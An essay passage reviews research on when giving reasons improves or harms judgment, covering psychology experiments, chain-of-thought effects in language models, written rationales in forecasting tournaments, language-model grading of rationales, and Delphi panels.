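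However, the tasks differed in several ways, such as one concerning feelings and the other quantities, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Calling a task intuitive just because stating reasons made people worse at it would also explain nothing, since a useful theory has to predict the result before anyone runs the experiment.

### Weighing cues or recalling cases

One such theory concerns how people use cues, the features of a case that help predict the answer. A loan officer can use a rule to weigh an applicant's income, debts and years in business, which psychologists call cue abstraction. Or she can recall earlier applicants who resembled this one, which they call exemplar memory. Her estimate is then in effect an average of the earlier applicants' outcomes, with the most similar applicants counting most. Suppose she remembers one borrower who repaid 90% of a loan and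 another who repaid 50%, and the new applicant seems three times as similar to the first. She would then expect the new applicant to repay (3 × 90 + 1 × 50) / 4 = 80%.

A rule is a list of cues and weights, so it is much easier to put into words than an overall resemblance to past cases. Having to give reasons might therefore push people towards rules, even in tasks where recalling cases works better.

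Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) tested this prediction in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. Participants looked at pictures of imaginary bugs and estimated how toxic each one was, on a scale from 0 to 50. Each bug had four features, such as the length of its legs and the number of spots on its back, which took values from 0 to 5. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for these values, toxicity in the additive task was

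4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d*

In the other task, the features interacted:

(4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d* + 2*abc* + *bcd*) / 8.5

In the additive task, raising *a* from 0 to 5 always adds 20 to the toxicity. In the interacting task, it adds about 2 if *b* and *c* are both 0, and about 32 if they are both 5. No single weight for *a* fits both cases, but someone who remembers a similar bug can come close to the right answer without knowing the formula. In the interacting task, participants whose answers fitted recall made smaller errors with new bugs than those whose answers fitted a rule.

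In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) reported three studies comparing process accountability, where people must justify how they reach their judgments, with outcome accountability, where they answer for the accuracy of the results. Process accountability consistently led to better judgments in additive tasks, where each cue contributes independently to the answer, but not in tasks where the cues interact. The researchers concluded that process accountability improves people's use of rules but doesn't change their use of recalled cases.

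Hoffmann and colleagues expected that having to explain judgments in the interacting task would lead people to abandon recall for rules and become less accurate. The 144 participants in this task made 250 judgments with feedback. One group had to explain 20 of these judgments well enough for another person to reproduce them, and better explanations raised their chance of winning a voucher. A second group only stated how much each feature had contributed, and a third explained nothing. Everyone then judged new bugs without feedback or explanations. Another 110 people did the additive task, half of them with explanations.

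| Task | Error after explaining | Error after stating contributions | Error after neither | Evidence for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting cues | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Additive cues | 6.2 | not tested | 5.8 | 11 to 1 |

The errors are roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the bug's true toxicity. The last column gives Bayes factors. For interacting cues, the data were 5.6 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did (0.180). For additive cues, they were 11 times as likely if explaining made no difference as if it improved accuracy (0.091). Explaining did not change people's methods either. In the interacting task, 49% of those who explained relied on recall, compared with 56% of those who did not, and the data were about 500 times as likely if explaining had no effect as if it had one.

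These results are better evidence against a benefit from explaining than against a harm. In both tasks, the people who explained their judgments made slightly larger errors. For interacting cues, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 points in favour of explaining to 1.7 points against it. Participants also explained fewer than one judgment in ten, and only after making it. They might have reacted differently if they had needed to think of reasons before every judgment, as in McMackin and Slovic's experiment.

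The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they used different comparison groups. De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability, while Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with no accountability. If outcome accountability makes judgments worse, process accountability will seem to improve them by comparison, even if it doesn't. Hoffmann and colleagues favour this reading, though they acknowledge two experiments by Ashton in the early 1990s in which stating reasons made judgments more accurate even without social pressure.

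Direct evidence that explaining disrupts recall is even scarcer. The closest result that Hoffmann and colleagues cite comes from DeCaro and colleagues, who videotaped people as they learned to sort objects into categories. The camera made people worse at learning categories that required them to combine several features, but not categories with a simple rule. But being filmed is not the same as giving reasons. McMackin and Slovic's finding that the task matters still holds, though nobody has shown that the distinction between rules and recalled cases explains it.

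### Thinking aloud and explaining

Some of the disagreement between experiments comes from what the experimenters asked people to say. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon proposed that putting thoughts into words changes them only when people have to report information they would not otherwise have attended to. A chess player who thinks aloud voices thoughts she was having anyway, but if an experimenter asks why she prefers knights to bishops, she has to work out an answer.

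Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this proposal in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), whether or not the task was mainly visual. Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance on average. Both thinking aloud and explaining tended to make people slower. The average benefit of explaining across many reasoning problems can hide harm in a few tasks of another kind. Ericsson (2002) discussed verbal overshadowing within the same theory. A witness who has to fill a page with details of a robber's face is doing more than voicing her thoughts.

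*Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) describes two studies that tested 201 people with verbal questions that have tempting wrong answers. An example of this type of question is "If a runner overtakes the person in second place, what place is she in?" Most people think of "first", but the answer is second. Participants who thought aloud did about as well as a control group.

Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020) gave a similar test to 1,748 people online and asked some of them to justify their answers. Justification improved scores, while making people wait before answering did not. On trick questions, at least, the benefit of having to give a reason therefore doesn't come only from the extra time it takes. The experiment on Chinese judges had left this open, because waiting a minute seemed to reduce their bias about as much as writing reasons.

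Such questions suit justification unusually well, because "first" stops seeming right once people try to defend it, and almost everyone knows enough to find the correct answer. Other problems require a rule that some people don't know. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. Most rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When asked for reasons, someone who doesn't think of this rule may just compare Linda with the stereotype more carefully.

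In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) gave 1,706 people problems of this kind. They told some to answer quickly and others to take their time, and let a control group work at its own pace. Rushing clearly made people less accurate, but the evidence that slowing down helped was equivocal, and any benefit was small. Knowing the relevant rule contributed separately to accuracy. Lawson and colleagues concluded that deliberate thinking works best when people both slow down and have knowledge that fits the problem. Learning to look for a comparison class may therefore help a forecaster more than being told to write three paragraphs.

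### When intuition deserves trust

How much harm stating reasons can do also depends on how good the judgment would have been without them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to reconcile their views on intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who made good decisions without comparing options. They agreed that an intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues.

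A task can follow regular patterns even when each outcome is uncertain. Poker players can't know the next card, but the odds stay the same from one game to the next, so a player can learn from thousands of hands. Experience without good feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, which gave him good reason to feel confident. Partly for this reason, Kahneman and Klein did not accept a person's confidence as evidence that an intuition is sound.

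Mill's dyer met both conditions, since dyes behave predictably and he saw the colour of every batch. The colonial governor is a doubtful case, because a judge rarely finds out whether he was right about who was lying. The diplomat who senses that talks are failing falls in between. He learns whether the talks succeeded, but often only years later, when the causes may be hard to separate.

We can use these conditions to judge when a tacit judgment is worth protecting, but not whether stating reasons will damage it. The basketball fans had years of results to learn from, and giving reasons lowered their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. When the conditions aren't met, a forecaster loses little by distorting her first impression. But her reasons may be no better, since an irregular environment is also hard to describe with a rule.

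### Language models on tasks where thinking harms people

Researchers can also study how the task matters by testing language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can ask the same model the same question with and without written reasoning, which is known as chain of thought. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2024) did this with six tasks from experiments in which deliberation or explanation had made people less accurate. Written reasoning greatly reduced the models' accuracy on three of them.

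One of the three used artificial grammars, sets of rules for stringing letters together. People can learn to recognise strings that follow the rules without being able to state them, and in some experiments they do worse when they try to put the rules into words. The researchers showed models 15 strings from a grammar and asked whether a new one belonged with them. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned in writing. Random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell less for most of the other models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse.

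The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7% on a subset of the problems, and GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. Part of that gap could come from other differences between the models.

A second task was based on the 1990 robbery experiments. Models saw a face and had to find the same person among five photographs, all of which fitted the same basic description. Accuracy fell in all six models, for example from 64.0% to 51.2% in GPT-4o, although one of the drops was not statistically significant. The photographs were still available while the models wrote, so fading memory can't explain the losses.

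In the remaining task, models had to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to. One feature correctly predicted the category of eight vehicles, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. The model saw the right answer after each guess and went through the list repeatedly until it made no mistakes. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. When it reasoned, it kept getting about eight vehicles right, as if it were still applying the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers told models to match licence plates, so the harm in this task came from the kind of reasoning that models produced by default.

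### Where the comparison with people fails

On the other three tasks, written reasoning had mixed effects. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. GPT-4o became much better at noticing it when it wrote out its reasoning, rising from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro became slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have learned a great deal of formal logic from their training data, whereas the people in the original experiment had no training in it.

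Another task was to judge how much water a glass must hold for the water to reach the rim at the same angle of tilt as in a glass of a different shape. People do better when they imagine tilting the glass than when they reason in words. Reasoning in words made no significant difference to the models' accuracy, perhaps because they lack the physical intuition that such reasoning can disrupt in people.

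The last task was a choice between apartments, taken from one of Dijksterhuis's experiments on unconscious thought. Written reasoning usually helped, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81% to 95% in the easiest version. Liu and colleagues point out that people had to choose from memory, while a model can reread every fact. But the task was already a poor example of deliberation harming people's choices, since the large experiment by Nieuwenstein and colleagues found that distracted people chose no better than those who deliberated.

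Liu and colleagues tested whether their choice of tasks found larger losses than a random choice would. They compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and written reasoning. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set showed as large an average loss. The test makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many of the 50 results came from different models doing the same task. Even so, the psychological experiments were a useful guide to where written reasoning might fail.

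### Models of 2026

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and it has since become harder to compare answers given with and without reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Many other models write out their reasoning even when a researcher asks for the answer alone. Ariel and colleagues therefore also forced direct answers by writing the opening words for the model and cutting it off soon afterwards. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, was 2.7 points more accurate with written reasoning than when asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points more accurate than when forced to answer directly. Experiments on people have a similar problem, because researchers can't stop a control group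 from silently thinking of reasons.

The effect of reasoning still varies with the task. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the entrance exam for American law schools. Switching on reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 points on logical reasoning questions but by only 0.2 on reading comprehension. *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers operations on individual letters, such as recognising palindromes. There, reasoning lowered the score of the open model Qwen3.6-27B from 95.2% to 88.6% when it had four examples to follow. Another open model, Gemma4-31B, did about equally well with or without reasoning.

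A result in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) resembles the artificial grammar task more closely. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to continue a numerical pattern. When they reasoned in writing, their accuracy was between 6% and 9%, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. But the answer with the highest internal probability in GPT-4o before it wrote anything was correct 21.4% of the time. The samples were small and all the questions used one prompt, so this is only a hint that GPT-4o had picked up a pattern its written reasoning did not use.

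Ignoring a learned pattern can also help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning reduced models' implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings. Its explanation is that implicit biases, like artificial grammars, are statistical patterns that a model has learned from examples.

Image tasks that are hard to put into words can gain or lose from stated reasons. *VisRes Bench* (2025) found that reasoning improved performance on visual puzzles in every model tested. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, studied simpler questions, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. On 2,850 questions, written reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Many of these losses came from one set of drawings in which the front shape was almost always the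 larger one. Without those drawings, three models still did significantly worse and one did better.

The strongest commercial models did not show this harm. On a harder set of questions about overlapping shapes, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.2% when it answered directly and 84.7% with written reasoning. The figures were 91.3% and 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 96.7% and 96.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The direct answers came from the lowest reasoning setting available, so they may have involved some reasoning, which would hide part of any difference. These questions resemble only the face task, so the results don't show whether reasoning still makes the newest models worse at learning grammars or exceptions.

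Zhang also tested why the open models did worse, using photographs and their mirror images. Mirroring a photograph swaps left and right, so a model that uses the picture should change its answer to "Is the dog left of the chair?". When seven open models answered directly, their answers mostly followed the picture. But after a model had written its reasoning about the original, showing it the mirror image hardly changed its answer. The models relied on their written reasoning, much as late describers in the robbery experiments may have relied on their own vague descriptions. Three commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered from the mirror image when it contradicted their reasoning.

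Relying on the text is harmful only when the text is wrong. When Zhang replaced the first spatial claim in the models' reasoning with a true one, five of six open models became 14 to 35 points more accurate than when they answered directly. Zhang therefore predicted how much written reasoning would change a model's accuracy by comparing the accuracy of what the model writes with the accuracy of its direct answers. On questions about depth in ordinary photographs, these predictions were off by 1.3 points on average.

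An editor could make a similar comparison by asking the ceasefire forecaster to record one probability before she writes anything and another after she finishes her rationale. Once the outcomes of many such forecasts were known, the editor could score both sets.

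## Written rationales in forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability of real events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile before a certain date, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Forecasters can usually add a written rationale, so researchers have tens of thousands of rationales for forecasts whose accuracy they can measure.

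Most of the evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them. Writing a rationale was optional, and many rationales explained nothing. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, counted 424,764 rationales. About 175,000 were one of ten common short phrases, and more than 37,000 read "Affirming prior forecast".

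### Grading the process or the accuracy

In the tournament's final season, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*) randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be graded on how they made their forecasts (process accountability), on their accuracy (outcome accountability) or on an equal mix of the two. About two-thirds worked in teams and the rest worked alone. Over ten months they could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Ebola would reach the European Union or whether Russia would annex more of Ukraine.

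Everyone in these groups first took a 90-minute online course. Its guidelines included looking for comparison classes, searching for information, updating forecasts over time, learning from past mistakes and allowing for unlikely events. The researchers told the process group that it would be graded on how well it followed such guidelines, so bad luck on a question could not lower its grades.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half was based on rationales that forecasters had marked as their most useful. Trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated each rationale from 1 to 5 for usefulness and how well it applied the guidelines, without seeing the accompanying probability. On average, about 11 people rated each rationale.

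The table gives the Brier score (counting both options) of each group's average forecast. The last two rows come from a separate platform, where the researchers ran a comparison with forecasters who were not accountable for anything.

| Graded on | Training | Platform | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Full course | Main | 0.330 |
| Process and accuracy | Full course | Main | 0.297 |
| Accuracy | Full course | Main | 0.277 |
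| Accuracy | None | Main | 0.269 |
| Accuracy | 15-minute course | Separate | 0.282 |
| Nothing | None | Separate | 0.411 |

The group graded on process did worse than the group graded on accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.330 against 0.277. On questions with two options, that is roughly the difference between always giving the correct option a 59% probability and always giving it 63%. The gap was smaller for individual forecasters than for the group averages. Individuals graded on process still had worse Brier scores, but the difference was only just significant, and it was not significant on another measure of accuracy.

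Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on questions that came up early in the season, but those graded on accuracy did better on later ones. Laboratory experiments had mostly favoured process accountability, but they usually lasted a single session, which left people little chance to learn from their results.

Feedback probably explains part of the difference. Forecasters graded on accuracy received a Brier score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Those graded on process learned the outcomes but didn't get a breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. The group graded on both received both kinds of feedback, and its individual members were about as accurate as those graded on accuracy alone, so having their explanations graded as well did little harm to their accuracy.

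### What the experiment leaves open

All three groups could write rationales, so the experiment shows what happens when organisers grade explanations instead of accuracy, but not whether forecasters who have to explain their numbers do better than those who only enter them.

The group with no accountability had by far the worst score, 0.411, but it doesn't clearly fill this gap because Chang and colleagues describe its creation inconsistently. They say in one passage that newcomers to the separate platform were randomly assigned either to this group or to one graded on accuracy, but in another that assignment was not random and the forecasters being compared were not well matched. If people with less interest in forecasting ended up in the group, it would have done badly under any rules.

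Its members also received no training and no feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, because training made no significant difference to the average forecasts of people graded on accuracy (0.277 with training and 0.269 without). The lack of feedback may have mattered more, because someone who never receives a score has less reason to update an old forecast, whether or not she has to explain it.

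The researchers also tested only one way of grading a process. They acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group.

### What the graders rewarded

Grading people on their rationales can improve their forecasts only if better rationales get higher ratings. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues tested this with 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales from the same season. A rationale's average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy.

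Raters preferred longer rationales, with a correlation of 0.62 between ratings and the square root of the word count, but length was almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.03). They also rated rationales full of facts highly. They largely overlooked extreme confidence, such as a flat statement that something will happen, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast after the researchers controlled for other features. Two people who rated the same rationales agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.33.

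The ratings roughly tracked who was good at forecasting but hardly predicted which single forecasts would be accurate. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, a forecaster's average rating had a correlation of 0.40 with her accuracy over the season. Luck partly explains why the ratings predicted accuracy better for forecasters than for single forecasts, since much of it evens out over a season.

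Forecasters graded on process wrote more but were not more accurate. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for people who wrote at least ten rationales of ten words or more. In the final season, trained forecasters who worked alone averaged 46 words per rationale, and those graded on process averaged 62. In teams, the figures were 54 and 73. On an accuracy scale where 0 is average and higher is better, people working alone scored 0.00 if they were graded on process and 0.01 if they were not. In teams, the scores were 0.18 and 0.21.

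This looks like the empty ritual that Tetlock and Mellers had warned intelligence agencies about. The guidelines may still have been good, since forecasters in all three groups who reported using them more often were more accurate. But when a grade depends on appearing to follow a guideline, some people will add a paragraph about past cases after they have chosen a forecast.

### What readers gained

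The raters had already forecast the same questions and could revise their forecasts after reading a rationale. Chang and colleagues used these revisions to measure what the raters learned. Raters changed their forecasts after 10.6% of readings when the writer was graded on process, 8.2% when the writer was graded on accuracy and 9.9% when the writer was graded on both.

Changes improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group the writer belonged to. Across all the groups, 85% of changes were improvements. If that rate applies to each group, a thousand readings of process-graded rationales would produce about 90 improved forecasts and 16 worse ones, compared with about 70 and 12 for accuracy-graded rationales. Process grading therefore seems to have helped readers a little, even though it did not help the writers. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because people who must defend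 their thinking have a reason to spell out knowledge that would otherwise remain tacit.

The 85% figure probably overstates how useful the rationales were. The researchers did not compare these changes with changes people made without reading anything. Suppose that in December a reader put the chance of a ceasefire by March at 30%, and she looks at the question again in February, when the fighting is still going on. She will probably lower her forecast, and probably be right to, whatever rationale she reads.

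The kind of rationale may matter too. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Schwartz and others, which found that readers made more accurate revisions after comments containing words that set one consideration against another, such as "though" and "whereas".

### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues analysed 69,263 rationales from the four seasons of the tournament to see whether the best forecasters explain themselves differently. To detect comparison classes, they trained a program on 200 rationales from a later tournament, half of which used a comparison class. In training, words such as "year", "average" and "between" proved to be good clues, and the program then gave every rationale a score from 0 to 1.

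In one of their examples, forecasters estimate the chance of a North Korean missile launch. A forecaster who wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention would get a low score, while one who noted that the last launch of such a missile was in 2017 would get a high score, because that fact is a starting point for estimating how often launches happen.

Another program measured how much a rationale weighed opposing views, as in "sanctions are hurting, however China may step in". The researchers distinguished this from giving more reasons on the same side, as in "sanctions are hurting, moreover the harvest was poor".

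They then averaged each forecaster's scores over a season. Accuracy correlated at 0.32 with using comparison classes and at 0.28 with weighing opposing views. Both correlations were significantly larger than the one between accuracy and length. In a 2019 tournament with 485 paid online workers, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.20. Listing many reasons on one side correlated less with accuracy, at 0.11. This fits the general-knowledge experiment by Koriat and colleagues, in which writing down a supporting reason did not improve people's calibration.

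A correlation of 0.32 means that differences in the use of comparison classes account for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Part of the correlation comes from including the "superforecasters", a small group whom the organisers had picked for their accuracy in earlier seasons and put together in teams. They wrote the longest rationales and had the best scores.

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) compared the 500 most accurate forecasters on the public website Good Judgment Open with the 500 least accurate. The accurate group wrote more, expressed more uncertainty, used more numbers and less emotional language, and referred more often to the past and less often to the present and future. A language model that had seen only each person's first rationale picked 100 people as likely to be accurate, and 67 of them were in the more accurate half. Picking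 100 people by the accuracy of their first forecast found 62.

### Why better rationales need not cause better forecasts

The link between writing about comparison classes and forecasting accurately does not show that organisers should require everyone to write about them. A forecaster who spends an evening reading about earlier peace talks will forecast better and will also have earlier talks to write about. Requiring a colleague who hasn't done the reading to mention earlier talks would not teach him what she learned. Intelligence, interest in the subject and time could also improve both the forecast and the rationale.

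The evidence on hedging shows that such a correlation can mislead. On Good Judgment Open, accurate forecasters expressed more uncertainty than inaccurate ones. But when Zong and colleagues compared forecasts by the same financial analyst, the accurate ones contained fewer uncertain statements. Good forecasters may hedge more because they know how much can go wrong, and still be right to sound surer when the evidence is strong. Telling everyone to hedge would not give them that judgment. In the Good Judgment Project, training reduced the use of tentative words, even though their use was associated with better accuracy.

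Experiments that change how people work give better evidence about causes. The next table shows the effects of three such changes, which Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues estimated from all four seasons. Accuracy is in standard deviations, and the figures for comparison classes are adjusted for rationale length.

| Change | Extra words per rationale | Rise in comparison-class score | Gain in accuracy |
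|---|---|---|---|
| Process accountability | 21 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Training | 16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Working in a team | 9 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Working in a team and process accountability increased writing about comparison classes equally, but working in a team improved accuracy more than four times as much. This suggests that writing about comparison classes was not what made people accurate. Process accountability also added the most words of any change, yet it improved accuracy the least. Its estimated benefit of 0.04 may even be too high, since process-graded forecasters did no better than other trained forecasters in the final season's raw averages.

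These estimates are less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because the researchers left out anyone who wrote fewer than ten substantial rationales. This excluded more than half of the forecasters graded on process, and those who remained may have been unusually keen.

Training has the strongest evidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a course lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years. A forecaster who would have scored 0.40 without the course would score between 0.36 and 0.38 with it. The course taught people to look for comparison classes before they chose a probability. Requiring a written rationale doesn't teach them to do that, and many will comply by describing whatever they already had in mind.

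Forecasters' own accounts of their methods were also unreliable. In the final season, they could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class, but how often they ticked it correlated at only 0.29 with how often the program found comparison classes in their texts. The program's scores also correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.33) than the ticks did (0.15).

Some of the mismatch could come from the program, since its scores correlated at only 0.52 with those of human readers. Forecasters might also think about past cases without mentioning them. But the result fits what Nisbett and Wilson found with the stockings. An editor who wants to know whether a forecaster used a comparison class should ask to see it.

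None of these tournament studies randomly assigned some forecasters to write rationales and others to enter only a number. The closest figures come from Karvetski, Huang and colleagues. Forecasters who wrote at least ten substantial rationales in a season scored 0.13 standard deviations better than the average for everyone who answered the same questions, and those who wrote at least one scored 0.06 better. But these forecasters chose to write, and the keenest probably wrote most. An organiser could run a fairer test by requiring a rationale on a random half of each forecaster's questions and scoring the two halves separately.

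### Scoring rationales with language models

The human graders in the accountability experiment were poor judges of which forecasts to trust, so asking for rationales might be more useful with better graders. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues tested a language model as a grader. They listed 60 patterns, such as oversimplification, reliance on gut feeling and statistical reasoning, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored 55,463 rationales from the tournament on every pattern, for about $400, and the researchers combined the results into one score per rationale.

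These scores correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. Older word-counting methods, including the comparison-class program, together had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39. The model also classified 77% of rationales as explaining what might cause an event, but only 19% as using statistics or the frequency of past events.

The scores were much better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by score, accuracy rose steeply across the lowest three groups and then almost levelled off. An editor could use the scores to decide which rationales to send back, but not to find the best forecast. Past accuracy is a better guide than the scores to who will do well next season (a correlation of 0.70 against 0.55), although newcomers have no past record.

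On the rationales that people had rated, GPT-4o's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the human ratings. The human raters were at a disadvantage because they saw only the text of each rationale. GPT-4o also saw the probability, and one of the most useful patterns was whether the probability matched the rationale.

GPT-4o might also have benefited from hindsight, because its training data included text written after the tournament ended. The researchers checked for this by applying the same scoring formula to 42,809 rationales from a newer study, whose questions closed in the summer of 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so hindsight can't explain most of the result.

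Human readers did better in the newer study. Their ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly higher than the model's, although the model was still better at identifying good forecasters. These readers rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts, rather than how well it applied a set of guidelines. That may be a better question, but the two studies also differed in their forecasters, their topics and how they measured accuracy. Readers in both studies favoured long rationales.

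The tournament's forecasters did not know that a language model would later grade their rationales. If they had known, they could have learned to replace "will" with "probably" and to mention a past case without changing how they thought, and the scores might have become as uninformative as the human ratings. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues also point out that a rationale can leave out tacit reasoning or contain a justification made up afterwards. For example, a diplomat with a good feel for negotiations might make an excellent forecast but get a low score for explaining it with "the mood has changed".

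### Delphi panels

Tournament teams exchange reasons along with links, numbers and encouragement, so their success doesn't show how much the reasons contribute. Delphi panels allow a more controlled test. In these panels, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of what the others said and then revise their own, often over several rounds. The anonymity keeps people from deferring to the most senior person. Some panels see only numbers, such as the median and range of the estimates, while others also see the reasons behind them.

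Written reasons can help panel members see whether their forecasts rest on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters start out thinking that a ceasefire has an even chance. Each then learns something that moves her to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If both read the same news report, they have one piece of evidence and should stay at 70%. If one read about a troop withdrawal and the other heard about an unrelated secret meeting, they have two. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. A panel that shares only numbers would see two forecasts of 70% in either case and could not tell whether the answer should be 70% or 84%.

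According to *Improving deliberation*, an online guide to group decisions, a 2001 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels beat a simple average of independent estimates in 12 of 14 studies. This supports the Delphi procedure as a whole but doesn't show that giving reasons made the estimates more accurate, because panel members also had several chances to reconsider them.

*The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 1996) describes an earlier experiment in which the same people forecast economic and political events under several Delphi-like procedures, with different feedback or none. A blog post, *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), summarises a comparison of this kind. People who saw reasons were less likely to change their forecasts than people who saw only statistics or simply answered again,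 but only the people who saw reasons became more accurate when they changed their forecasts. The post also mentions a study in which panels that saw reasons along with the median and range were more accurate than panels that saw only those statistics.

A plausible explanation is that people far from the median feel pressure to move toward it whether or not they are wrong, but a reason sways them only if they find it convincing. As in the tournament, the benefit goes to those who read the reasons, and it depends on whether they can tell good reasons from bad ones. The evidence is thin, though, and Delphi experiments vary so much in their questions, panels and feedback that the results of one may not apply to another.

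*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes what can happen when people see others' answers without the reasons for them. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, saw a summary of other people's answers and revised their own. They influenced each other substantially, even on purely logical questions, where an answer's popularity doesn't prove it right. The groups' final performance depended heavily on how tricky the question was. When a question has a tempting wrong answer, people who see only the totals are likely to move towards it, while one person's explanation might have corrected the mistake.

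### Reasoning as a social skill

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have proposed a theory that would explain why reasons seem to help readers more than writers. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for conversation. People produce arguments to convince others, and they examine other people's arguments to avoid being misled. On this view, someone trying to convince others should look mostly for reasons on her own side and start with whatever comes easily, since her listeners will tell her if it isn't good enough. The listeners should be more demanding because they have more to lose from a bad argument.

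People reasoning alone still look mostly for reasons that support their own side, but nobody objects to those reasons. The theory therefore predicts that writing a rationale in private will correct few mistakes, and that arguing with people who disagree will correct more. It also predicts that a group whose members already agree will become more confident but not more accurate, because none of them has a motive to object.

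Several results fit the first half of this account. When Koriat and colleagues told volunteers to write reasons against their own answers, some wrote reasons in favour anyway. People in Fisher and Keil's experiment rated their own arguments more highly than independent judges did. In the tournament, working in teams improved accuracy more than training or process accountability did. The Delphi panellists who saw reasons behaved like demanding listeners, since they changed their minds less often but more beneficially.

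The tournament's ratings are harder for Mercier and Sperber's theory to explain. If people are good at judging other people's arguments, experienced forecasters should have given higher ratings to the rationales behind accurate forecasts, but the ratings were barely related to accuracy and rose with length. Mercier and Sperber could reply that the raters were scoring a stranger's text against a checklist and couldn't question the writer. In a real argument, someone who doubts the choice of comparison cases can ask why the writer left out two wars, and the writer has to answer or change her forecast.

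That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the theory's claim. A rationale that people only read and grade would bring little of the benefit, most of which would come from someone answering it. The teams also worked under favourable conditions. Their members wanted to be right, often knew different things and usually found out within months who had been right, whereas people who argue about AI catastrophe may have to wait decades.

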